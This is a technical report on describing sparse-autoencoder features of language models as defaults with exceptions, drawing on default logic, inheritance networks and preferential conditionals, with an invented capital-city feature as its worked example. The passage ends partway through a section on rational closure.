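# Describing the features of AI models as defaults with exceptions

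## Features, their descriptions, and what a default is

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what an AI system does in terms of its internal mechanisms. Most of the work concerns language models, which are neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict what comes next. A running network computes a very large number of intermediate values, and researchers try to work out what those values correspond to. They usually end up describing one component of the network with a short phrase in plain English, such as "days of the week" or "legal clauses".

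People act on these phrases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose components partly by their automated descriptions, then used those components to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training. A phrase that is wrong about when a component is active can lead an auditor to look in the wrong place.

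Researchers usually word feature descriptions like dictionary definitions. A description can also be written as a default, which in logic is a rule that normally holds but does not hold when an exception applies. "Birds fly" is a default. Someone who learns that a particular bird is a penguin drops the conclusion that it flies but keeps the rule. An exception is a narrower condition, such as being a penguin, that withdraws or reverses the conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because learning more can remove a conclusion.

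### Where features come from

In this report, a feature is a component of a network that has one activation value per input. An input is a token together with the text before it. The simplest kind of feature is a neuron, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* as one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer. They count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive.

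A single neuron often fires on inputs with nothing obvious in common. This property, called polysemanticity, frustrated early researchers. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If this is right, directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, are better units to describe than single neurons, but researchers have to find them before describing them.

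The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An autoencoder, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, is a network whose training makes its output match its input. An SAE does this for a language model's internal state, under pressure to use only a few entries from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version in two equations, an encoder and a decoder. For an SAE with $n$ features, numbered $i = 1$ to $n$, they amount to:

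$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state, a list of numbers. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b$, measures how well the remainder matches the feature's learned pattern $e_i$, adds a learned constant $c_i$, and sets any negative result to zero. The result, $z_i$, is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$, sums the results and adds the offset back, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, which pushes most activations to zero.

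Gao and colleagues preferred a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input. Under TopK, a feature can match an input fairly well and still be set to zero because other features match it better. They used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

The equations don't refer to concepts. The training objective rewards good reconstruction from few features, so a feature that tracks "days of the week" is at best a by-product. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a feature's description as a hypothesis that further inputs can confirm or refute.

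### How a feature gets its description

With millions of features, nobody can write the descriptions by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that has become typical. They first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked, and asked for a description. One feature fired on phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". Finally, they gave a scoring model the description and a mix of new snippets, and asked it to pick out the ones on which the feature fires. Writing the descriptions cost about $200 per million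 features.

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the snippets that activate a feature most strongly are concise but miss much of what the feature fires on, while descriptions based on snippets drawn evenly from all activation strengths can be too broad to mean much.

Recent pipelines follow the same design. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explaining model had to write a single sentence of at most 120 tokens. The scoring model then saw up to 50 snippets on which the feature fires, 50 random ones on which it does not, and up to 50 harder ones on which it does not fire but a similar feature does. For *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model screened features and was told to reject any that mix unrelated meanings, and to accept a comma-separated description only if its terms describe "one unified local property". Requiring one sentence or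 one property is sensible, but it leaves little room for an exception.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the choice of corpus, sample, explaining model and wording together affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. Comparing two forms of description therefore means little unless the rest of the pipeline stays fixed.

### Precision, recall and the crisp reading

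Before scoring a description, one must decide what it means. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, adopt the strictest reading, which treats the description as an exact definition: the feature fires on an input if and only if the description applies to that input. Gao and colleagues set the same standard when they look for simple explanations "that are both necessary and sufficient" for a feature to fire.

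A crisp definition can be wrong in two ways, which precision and recall measure separately. Precision is the share of inputs matching the description on which the feature fires. Recall is the share of inputs on which the feature fires that match the description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets. In a test set of six pictures, it fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

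| Description | Pictures that match | Of those, neuron fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

A description has lower recall if it is too narrow and lower precision if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues give a real example of a description that is too broad. The feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the description "stop" covers all of those cases but also every other use of the word. The description still scored highly under an early method that depended mostly on recall.

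Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for 300 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, sampled from the descriptions with the highest automated scores. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Read as strict definitions, even these descriptions were wrong about a third of the inputs they covered and missed half of the inputs that activated the neuron.

Methods have improved since. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that a judge model given a description of a neuron in a much newer model can predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fires. But the comparison was with random text, which seldom resembles what a neuron fires on, so the result is little evidence of how well the judge handles similar text that doesn't make the neuron fire.

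The people and models who write descriptions may not intend the crisp reading. Huang and colleagues quote the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and point out that it is unclear whether this covers question marks. Another description is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". Words such as "mostly" and "often" suggest a rule with exceptions, but they have no agreed meaning that a scorer could check.

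### Three ways a crisp definition can fail

Some features have several unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that contributes the name "John" in two settings, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A description of these settings must join them with "or", but it needs no default because neither setting is an exception to the other.

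Researchers now disagree about how many neurons respond to unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, helped persuade the field that superposition was everywhere. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one recent language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a single concept, which, as Tigges and colleagues note, partly determines whether a neuron has one meaning or two.

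Other features follow one general rule with gaps. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron described as "days of the week", which fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but did not fire on "Thursday" in another. If it generally does not fire on "Thursday", the right description is "days of the week, except Thursday". Defaults are meant to handle this kind of failure. But a single failure on "Thursday" could be a fluke, and a gap counts as an exception only if someone can state the condition that produces it.

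Some gaps resist that. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in TopK SAEs a feature that looks clear on its strongest examples can drop out when the same meaning appears in different words. It happens mostly to rare features, and one can predict it from how close the feature sits to the cutoff for the $k$ largest activations. The cause is competition between features, and there may be no property of the text to name. The best a description could do is add "normally". (Absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, is a more promising source of gaps that one can state.)

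Some gaps are better handled by narrowing the definition than by adding an exception. For example, Gao and colleagues' feature is better described as "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" than as "'stop', except where no 'don't' or 'can't' comes before it". Both descriptions are accurate, but the exception in the second presumably covers most uses of the word.

Finally, activation can be a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, for sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open interpretability tools, found that weak activations tend to fit a feature's description less well than strong ones. Steam engines are weaker cases of what the *Titanic* neuron responds to rather than exceptions, so an accurate description gives either a threshold or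 a scale ("strongest on the *Titanic*, weaker on other ships").

Leaving an "or" out of a feature's description lowers recall, because the feature fires on inputs the description doesn't cover. Leaving out an exception lowers precision, because the description then covers inputs on which the feature doesn't fire. If activation is graded, both measures depend on the threshold for counting the feature as active. Low precision suggests a missing exception but doesn't prove it, since a description that is too broad also lowers precision.

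### An invented example: the capital-city feature

The following feature is invented, and so are its numbers. It fires on the names of capital cities, except where the name stands for a government, as in "Washington said on Tuesday that it would respond". Headlines are an exception to that exception, so the feature does fire in "Washington warns Tehran". Here are three descriptions of it.

- Crisp definition: "Fires if and only if the text contains a capital-city name that either does not stand for a government or appears in a headline."
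- List of cases: "Capital-city name used for the city, in running text: fires. Capital-city name used for the city, in a headline: fires. Capital-city name used for a government, in a headline: fires. Capital-city name used for a government, in running text: silent. Any other text: silent."
- Default with exceptions: "Normally fires on capital-city names. Exception: silent where the name stands for a government. Exception to that: fires if the name is in a headline."

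The default form relies on two conventions. The first, called specificity, is that a narrower rule overrides a wider one, so the headline rule overrides the government rule. The second is that the feature does not fire where no rule applies. This suits SAE features well because, according to Paulo and colleagues, a typical one fires on less than 0.01% of contexts.

If every capital-city name in a collection of texts means either the city or the government, the three descriptions agree on every input, so they have identical precision and recall. But they differ in length. The crisp definition has 24 words, the default 25 and the list 44. Another condition that mattered in every case could double the length of the list, but would add only a clause to each of the other two. Defaults are shorter than lists, but there is no general reason to expect them to be shorter than a well-made definition.

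A reader can also use the default with exceptions after reading only part of it, whereas half of the crisp definition is not a usable description. Suppose the collection has 100 capital-city names, of which 15 stand for governments, and 3 of those 15 appear in headlines. The feature fires on 88 of the names. The default's first sentence alone has precision 0.88 and recall 1. Adding the first exception raises precision to 1 and lowers recall to 85/88, or 0.97. Adding the last exception brings both to 1.

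The descriptions differ most on inputs outside the collection. In "Washington won in overtime", the name stands for a sports team. Under the crisp definition, the feature should fire, because a team is not a government. Under the list, it should be silent, because teams have no line of their own and so fall under "any other text". Under the default, it should fire, but only "normally", since nobody has checked this case. If the feature turns out to be silent, the crisp definition is false, whereas the default gains an exception and the rest of it still holds. One could call this robustness, but one could equally object that a rule that can absorb any counterexample no longer predicts anything.

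The default form could be better in four ways. It could be truer, but the three descriptions agree on every input in the collection, so only new inputs or the network's internal workings could show that. It could be easier to score, provided that the test contains sentences like "Washington said", on which the feature does not fire although they closely resemble inputs on which it does. It could save work, if finding and writing down the exceptions is less trouble than dealing with the errors of a plain label. It could also be safer for a human reader, unless readers remember "capital cities" and forget the exceptions.

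## Default logic and inheritance networks

A description written as defaults with exceptions relies on specificity, meaning that narrower rules override broader ones, and it leaves open any case that no rule covers. AI researchers formalized both ideas in the late 1970s and the 1980s because they wanted programs that could reason sensibly from incomplete knowledge. Default logic, which Antoniou (1999) calls "perhaps the most prominent method for nonmonotonic reasoning", adds a new kind of inference rule to ordinary logic. Inheritance networks, which are diagrams of classes joined by arrows, can express much less than default logic, but they have this priority for narrower rules built in.

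### Why ordinary implication is not enough

For a single input, let $C$ mean that it is a capital-city name, $G$ that the name stands for a government, $H$ that it appears in a headline, and $F$ that the feature fires. The symbol $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and $\lnot$ means "not". In classical logic, the description becomes a capital rule, a government rule and a headline rule, none of which allows exceptions:

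$$C \to F \qquad\quad C \land G \to \lnot F \qquad\quad C \land G \land H \to F$$

In "Washington said on Tuesday that it would respond", both $C$ and $G$ are true, so the capital rule gives $F$ and the government rule gives $\lnot F$. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the description is useless for that sentence.

Reiter made this point in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) with the rules that birds fly, that penguins are birds, and that penguins don't fly, and called the combination inconsistent. Strictly, these rules can all be true, but only if there are no penguins. Similarly, the capital-city rules can all be true only if no capital-city name ever stands for a government.

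The obvious repair is to write the exceptions into the condition, as the crisp definition does:

$$C \land (\lnot G \lor H) \to F$$

Reiter objects that this repair blocks the ordinary conclusion. To show that Tweety flies, one would first have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on for every other exception. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot prove any of this.

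The objection is weaker against feature descriptions than against "birds fly", because a judge who scores a description usually has the text at hand and can see whether "Washington" stands for a government. But a 32-token snippet may not show whether the words come from a headline, and nobody can check for undiscovered exceptions. The crisp definition therefore works well for a reader who can see everything relevant about the input, and default logic is mainly useful to readers who can't.

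### Defaults and extensions

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed that conclusions drawn by default are beliefs which later observations may overturn. A default has three parts:

$$\frac{\alpha : \beta}{\gamma}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the prerequisite, $\beta$ the justification and $\gamma$ the conclusion. The default permits a reasoner who believes $\alpha$ to conclude $\gamma$, as long as $\beta$ is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes. In a "normal" default, the justification and the conclusion are the same statement. The capital-city description, written with normal defaults, is:

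$$\frac{C : F}{F} \qquad\quad \frac{C \land G : \lnot F}{\lnot F} \qquad\quad \frac{C \land G \land H : F}{F}$$

The capital rule now means "if the input is the name of a capital city and nothing you believe rules out the feature firing, conclude that it fires".

There is a circularity in this. Which defaults apply depends on what the reasoner believes, and what the reasoner believes depends on which defaults apply. Reiter dealt with it by defining an extension, which is a set of beliefs that one may reasonably hold given the facts and the defaults. Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, gives the definition as follows. Let $W$ be the set of known facts and $S$ any set of statements. Then $\Gamma(S)$ is the smallest set that

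- contains every fact in $W$,
- contains everything that follows logically from its own members, and
- contains $\gamma$ for every default whose prerequisite $\alpha$ is in $\Gamma(S)$ and for which $\lnot\beta$ is not in $S$.

A set $E$ is an extension if and only if $\Gamma(E) = E$. To find an extension, one guesses a set of beliefs, uses the guess only to decide which justifications are consistent, rebuilds the beliefs from the facts, and checks whether the result matches the guess. This excludes sets that contain unsupported beliefs or omit a conclusion the defaults require.

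Suppose a reader knows only that the input is a capital-city name, so $W = \{C\}$. If the reader guesses that the feature fires, the capital rule applies and the rebuilt set contains $F$, which matches the guess. If the reader guesses that the feature doesn't fire, the capital rule can't apply and no other rule adds $\lnot F$, so the rebuilt set contains neither $F$ nor $\lnot F$ and the guess fails. If the reader assumes neither, the capital rule applies and adds $F$, so this guess fails too. There is therefore one extension, and in it the feature fires.

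Now take "Washington said on Tuesday", where $W = \{C, G, \lnot H\}$. The headline rule is irrelevant because its prerequisite is false.

| Guess | Capital rule | Government rule | Rebuilt set contains | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | applies | does not apply | $F$ | yes |
| silent | does not apply | applies | $\lnot F$ | yes |
| neither | applies | applies | $F$ and $\lnot F$ | no |

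There are two extensions, and they differ on whether the feature is active. The government rule has a narrower prerequisite than the capital rule, but the definition of an extension does not rank rules by how narrow their prerequisites are, so it gives no reason to prefer the extension in which the feature is inactive.

### Making the exception win

Normal defaults have this property in general, and Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) call it semi-monotonicity in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*. If one adds normal defaults to a set of normal defaults, every old extension is contained in some new one. So if the capital rule alone lets a reader conclude that the feature fires, adding the government rule as another normal default can create a second possibility but cannot remove the first.

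An exception that has no exceptions of its own is easier to handle than one that is itself a default. The describer can add it to the facts as a classical implication, which makes the default's conclusion inconsistent with the facts whenever the exception applies. If the feature were inactive on every government use, including those in headlines, the describer could add $C \land G \to \lnot F$ to $W$ and leave the capital rule unchanged.

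Etherington illustrates it with the rules that adults are typically employed, that high-school dropouts are typically adults, and that high-school dropouts are typically not employed. As normal defaults, these give two extensions for a dropout, one with a job and one without. The remedy is to add a blocking condition to the justification of the adult rule, so that it doesn't apply to anyone known to be a dropout. Reiter and Criscuolo call such defaults "semi-normal". For the capital-city feature, the same remedy gives:

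$$\frac{C : F \land \lnot G}{F} \qquad\quad \frac{C \land G : \lnot F \land \lnot H}{\lnot F} \qquad\quad \frac{C \land G \land H : F}{F}$$

Each input now has exactly one extension, and the conclusion changes as the reader learns more about the text:

| What the reader knows about "Washington" | Rule that applies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| It is a capital-city name | capital | fires |
| It also stands for a government | government | silent |
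| It also appears in a headline | headline | fires |

Classical logic cannot produce this behaviour, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. An old example of the pattern comes from Etherington: molluscs normally have shells, cephalopods are molluscs but normally have none, and nautiluses are cephalopods that do have shells.

The drawback is that each rule must mention its exceptions. If the feature turns out not to activate on sports teams, the describer must add a team rule and edit the capital rule, whose justification becomes $F \land \lnot G \land \lnot T$, where $T$ means that the name stands for a team. Reiter and Criscuolo conclude that default theories lack extensibility, since anyone who adds a default must check how it interacts with the existing ones. This weakens one attraction of the default form, which is that a new exception can leave the rest of the description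 unchanged. That works only if readers already know that narrower rules override broader ones, and default logic doesn't include that principle.

Semi-normal defaults can also fail to have any extension. Etherington gives three rules that form a circle, for arbitrary statements $A$, $B$ and $C$: conclude $A$ unless $B$, conclude $B$ unless $C$, and conclude $C$ unless $A$. Applying any one rule leaves another that must also be applied, but applying two removes the justification for one of them. Etherington could find no natural case of this kind, and proved that semi-normal theories without such circles always have at least one extension. A description of a single feature with nested exceptions has no circle. One could arise if descriptions referred to other features, for example if each of three features were described as firing unless the next one in the circle did.

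There are two ways to avoid semi-normal defaults. Reiter and Criscuolo point out that normal defaults are enough if the exceptional case is unusual. The describer adds the default that capital-city names do not stand for governments, makes the capital rule require $C \land \lnot G$ instead of $C$, and treats headlines likewise. This is accurate enough for the invented collection, in which 85 of the 100 names stand for the city. The other way is to keep the original normal defaults and rank them, so that a reasoner applies the headline rule first, then the government rule, then the capital rule. Somebody has to supply the ranking, although a later method, rational closure, computes one from the rules.

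### Silence where no rule applies

The convention that a feature does not fire where no rule applies is a version of Reiter's closed-world assumption. An airline timetable lists only the flights that exist, so a traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow concludes that there isn't one. The airline doesn't have to print the far longer list of flights it doesn't run. A feature description that lists only the inputs on which the feature fires saves space in the same way.

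If "the feature is silent" were written as a normal default with no prerequisite, it would conflict with the capital rule and produce two extensions for every capital-city name. It therefore also needs a blocking condition, so that the feature is taken to be silent unless the input is a capital-city name.

Reiter warns that the assumption requires perfect knowledge of the subject. If the compiler of a timetable doesn't know whether a flight from Vancouver to Chicago exists and leaves it out, readers will conclude that there is no such flight. Feature descriptions are often written with similarly incomplete knowledge. Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons, and a reader who assumed that a neuron didn't fire wherever its description didn't apply would have been wrong about roughly half of the inputs on which the neurons fired. Because features fire rarely, the reader would still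 have been right about nearly all inputs, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

### Inheritance networks

In an inheritance network, nodes stand for classes or individuals. A positive link from A to B means that As are normally Bs, and a negative link means that As are normally not Bs. A path is a chain of links, followed in the direction of the arrows, in which only the last link may be negative. Each path is an argument about whether the thing at its start belongs to the class at its end. The capital-city feature needs five links:

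- Government uses in headlines are government uses.
- Government uses are capital-city names.
- Capital-city names are normally inputs on which the feature fires.
- Government uses are normally *not* inputs on which the feature fires.
- Government uses in headlines are normally inputs on which the feature fires.

To apply the network to "Washington said on Tuesday", we add a node for "Washington" and link it to government uses. Two paths now lead from the word to firing. One passes through government uses and then capital-city names and ends in a positive link, while the other passes through government uses alone and ends in a negative link. The negative path wins by preemption, the rule that a path based on a more specific class defeats a conflicting path based on a more general one. Government uses count as more specific than capital-city names because the path from "Washington" to capital-city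 names passes through them. In "Washington warns Tehran", the word belongs to government uses in headlines, whose positive link preempts the negative one.

No link here includes a list of its exceptions. To record that the feature doesn't fire on sports teams, the describer adds a node for team names, with a positive link to capital-city names and a negative link to firing, and changes nothing else. This is much closer to how the English description is supposed to work than either set of defaults above.

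Early systems tried to get the same effect more simply by always preferring the shorter path. That would work in the example, but *A Clash of Intuitions*, by Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, explains that it fails if the network contains a link that is true but redundant. Their example is Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are normally grey and royal elephants normally aren't, so Clyde shouldn't be grey. But if someone also records directly that Clyde is an elephant, the path to "grey" is as short as the path to "not grey". The same thing would happen if an automatic tagger labelled "Washington" both as a capital-city name and as a government. Preemption still gives the right answer, because there is still a path from the word through government uses to capital-city names. David Touretzky's 1986 book *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems* gave this idea a sound formal basis.

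Chaining links can also lead to unwarranted conclusions, because "normally" is not transitive. Reiter and Criscuolo observe that dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but it does not follow that dropouts are typically employed. Likewise, suppose a feature normally fires on English prose, and error messages are normally English prose. A network with only these two links supports the conclusion that the feature fires on error messages, and nothing in the network contradicts it, even if nobody has tested the feature on error messages.

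### When neither rule is narrower

Preferring the more specific rule doesn't resolve every conflict. In the standard example, the Nixon diamond, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither class contains the other, so neither rule is an exception to the other.

Suppose a feature normally fires on medical text and normally doesn't fire on code. These two rules conflict on the source code of a program that calculates drug doses, which is both medical text and code. In default logic, the rules give one extension in which the feature fires and one in which it doesn't. In an inheritance network, they give two conflicting paths, neither of which preempts the other.

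A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion in such a case. A credulous reasoner accepts as much as possible and keeps the incompatible conclusions in separate extensions, which gives two acceptable views. A describer can treat these as two hypotheses to test. The sceptical answer is the more honest prediction, but automated scoring can't record it. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, for example, any snippet that the scoring model doesn't pick counts as a prediction of silence. The convention about silence raises the same problem, so a describer who adopts it should say whether an unresolved conflict counts as "no rule applies". If it does, the description turns "unknown" into "silent".

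The shorter-path method goes wrong here as well. Reiter and Criscuolo change the example so that Republicans are typically hawks and no hawk is a pacifist. The path to "not a pacifist" is now one step longer, so the method implies that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist. Similarly, someone describing a feature could change the prediction for medical software by writing that code is "structured text" and that the feature is normally inactive on structured text, without having learned anything about the feature.

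Sceptics also disagree about what follows from an unresolved conflict. Suppose a second feature normally fires when the medical feature does, but normally doesn't fire on text full of numbers, such as the dosing program. On a simple sceptical approach, the medical feature's activity is undecided, so it supports no conclusion about the second feature. Only the numbers rule then applies, and the sceptic concludes that the second feature doesn't fire. Touretzky and colleagues suggest that it might be better to pass the ambiguity on. The medical feature might be firing, in which case the second might be too, so the sceptic should reserve judgement about both. This cautious approach seems clearly better for descriptions that refer to other features. But when Touretzky and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether its conclusions could be computed without first working out all the credulous extensions.

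Another disagreement is about preemption itself. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically don't. Under one version of preemption, called off-path, it follows that George doesn't drink beer, since marines drink it only because they are men and the chaplain rule overrides the rule about men. Under a stricter version, called on-path, the case is ambiguous, because the path from George through marines to men doesn't pass through chaplains. Touretzky and colleagues say the answer depends mainly on how often marines drink beer. The network doesn't contain that number, so they don't think its shape can decide the case.

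A similar case arises for the capital-city feature when "Washington" stands for a government in a photo caption. Names in captions are capital-city names, and captions have no separate rule. Off-path preemption predicts that the feature won't fire, while on-path preemption makes no prediction. If the feature fires on nearly every name in a caption, whatever the name stands for, the off-path prediction is wrong.

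Touretzky and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best approach. *A Skeptic's Menagerie*, a later paper by Touretzky, Thomason and Horty, found that subtle differences in how a system constructs arguments can greatly change both its conclusions and its efficiency. *Making the right exceptions*, by Bastiaanse and Veltman, has since offered a principled way to handle conflicting defaults, with a semantic theory and a network algorithm that agree wherever both apply. But someone who writes "normally" and "except" without saying which system they mean has not fully specified what their description predicts. Experiments are needed to find out whether human readers follow any of these systems.

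### What inference costs

Reasoning with defaults can require a lot of computation. Every default requires a check that a set of beliefs is consistent, and Reiter and Criscuolo note that no general procedure can confirm this in full first-order logic, which allows statements about all individuals. Reasoning is more manageable but still hard in propositional logic, which uses simple true-or-false statements like $C$ and $G$. *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* (Stillman, 1992) showed that deciding whether a conclusion belongs to some extension is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and that deciding whether it belongs to every extension is $\Pi_2^p$-complete. Both results hold even if all the defaults are normal.

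These classes are on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP, on the first level, contains problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Checking a proposed solution to a second-level problem can be as hard as solving a first-level problem. In default logic, a proposed solution is a choice of which defaults to apply, and checking it means testing whether their justifications are consistent with everything the reasoner then believes. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind in polynomial time.

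Some kinds of inheritance take much less computation because a network has only classes and links, with no arbitrary logical formulas. Stein's *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance* gives a tractable algorithm for credulous inheritance, which computes what might be true. Earlier tractable theories mostly covered only sceptical inheritance, which computes what must be true.

Worst-case complexity hardly matters for a description of one feature. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Complexity would become a serious concern only when reasoning jointly about thousands of descriptions that refer to one another.

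Reiter and Criscuolo also suggest a shortcut that would help a human reader. Checking every known exception to decide whether Tweety can fly is slow because there are so many. It is quicker to start from what one knows about Tweety and see whether it leads to any of them. Similarly, someone using a description with forty exceptions could look up only those that the text they are examining brings to mind. A sports report, for example, would lead them to the exception about teams, and they would not need to check the other thirty-nine. This works only if the description is organised so that readers can find the relevant exception.

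### Using the formalisms to write descriptions

Both formalisms suggest a way to check a draft description of a model. Reiter and Criscuolo proposed a tool for maintaining large collections of defaults. It would look for pairs of rules with opposite conclusions, try to prove that no case could fall under both, and otherwise ask the designer what to assume about the overlap. Someone describing a model can do the same, but should also check whether one rule's condition is narrower, in which case the narrower rule overrides the other. If neither rule is narrower and some input could satisfy both conditions, the description is incomplete because it doesn't settle what the model does with that input.

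Someone describing a feature is also better placed than the designer of a database about birds, because they can test how the feature responds to medical software instead of relying on intuition. They can collect examples, run the model on them and see whether the feature fires. If it usually does, they add the rule "normally fires on medical software", which overrides the rule about code because it is narrower than both of the conflicting rules. If the feature fires on half the examples for no apparent reason, they should leave the conflict open and note this in the description.

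Neither formalism represents frequencies. Reiter and Criscuolo distinguish two senses of "most". "Most birds fly" describes a typical bird, and default logic was made for such statements. "Most voters prefer Carter" is only a claim about a majority, and it does not justify concluding that a particular voter, Maureen, prefers Carter. Measurements of features produce the second kind of statement. The capital-city feature fires on 88 of the 100 names in the invented collection, but the logic does not determine whether 88%, or 60%, is enough for "normally".

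The word "normally" can also mislead when the collection changes. In a set of diplomatic reports, 80 of every 100 capital-city names might stand for governments in running text, so the feature would not fire on most of them. The three rules would still give the right answer for every input that a reader can see in full. But a reader who knew only that the text contained "Paris" would conclude that the feature fires, and would usually be wrong. "Normally" indicates only which rule overrides which, so the describer has to report the frequencies separately.

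Default logic also lacks degrees of activation, since $F$ is either true or false. A graded feature such as Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron would need separate statements such as "activation above 1" and "activation above 5", each with its own defaults. Even the fact that any activation above 5 is also above 1 would have to be added to $W$ by hand.

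## When a list of rules and exceptions has one meaning

In default logic, the describer has to say which rule overrides which, and theories of inheritance resolve some conflicts differently, so two careful readers can get different predictions from the same description. A third approach computes the priorities from the rules. Systems that take this approach can also give different answers, but Madzime and Meyer (2026) prove in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning* that three of them give the same answer on every fully described input if the rules meet one condition. An editor can check whether a draft description meets that condition.

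### "If A, normally B"

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, write a default as a conditional, $\alpha \mathrel{|\!\sim} \beta$, which they read as "if $\alpha$, normally $\beta$". Given a list of conditionals, the logic determines which other conditionals follow. The capital-city description becomes:

$$C \mathrel{|\!\sim} F \qquad\quad C \land G \mathrel{|\!\sim} \lnot F \qquad\quad C \land G \land H \mathrel{|\!\sim} F$$

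The position of "normally" changes what a rule means. Since birds normally fly, we can reasonably accept that a bird is normally either not a penguin or able to fly, but it doesn't follow that penguins normally fly. Similarly, in the invented collection of 100 capital-city names, "either the name does not stand for a government or the feature fires" is true of 88 names, yet the feature fires on only 3 of the 15 names that do stand for a government. Kraus and colleagues complain that default logic treats the two kinds of statement alike once the reader knows that the condition holds.

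They then ask what rules any sensible "normally" should obey. Their central system, called P, has six:

- If $\alpha$, normally $\alpha$.
- Logically equivalent conditions have the same normal consequences.
- Whatever follows logically from a normal consequence is also a normal consequence.
- Cut: if it will normally rain tonight, and the horse Fireball normally wins tomorrow if it rains tonight, then Fireball normally wins tomorrow.
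- Cautious monotonicity: if it will normally rain tonight, and Fireball normally wins tomorrow, then Fireball normally wins even if it rains tonight.
- Or: if the party is normally great when John comes, and normally great when Cathy comes, then it is normally great when at least one of them comes.

Cut and cautious monotonicity together mean that learning something one already expected changes no conclusions.

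We can also think about these rules by ordering all possible situations from more to less normal. Then $\alpha \mathrel{|\!\sim} \beta$ holds if $\beta$ is true in all of the most normal situations where $\alpha$ is true. Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of conditionals obeys the six rules if and only if some such ordering generates it.

A describer who writes an exception in this logic also implies, perhaps without expecting to, that the exception is unusual. The feature fires in the most normal situations with a capital-city name. If the name stood for a government in one of those situations, that situation would also be among the most normal government uses, where the feature does not fire. The feature cannot both fire and not fire, so capital-city names normally do not stand for governments. This holds for the invented collection but not for the diplomatic reports, in which most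 of the names stand for governments.

System P allows too few conclusions to use on its own. It does not let us infer from "the feature normally fires on capital-city names" that the feature normally fires on capital-city names in sentences that mention a price, even though nothing suggests that prices matter. Kraus and colleagues favour adding a principle called rational monotonicity, under which a reasoner gives up a conclusion only after learning something they had expected to be false. For example, if the party will normally be great, and nobody expects Peter to stay away, then it should normally be great even if Peter comes.

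### Computing the priorities

*What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) presents a way to add such conclusions without adding too many. The method, called rational closure, ranks every condition by how exceptional it is.

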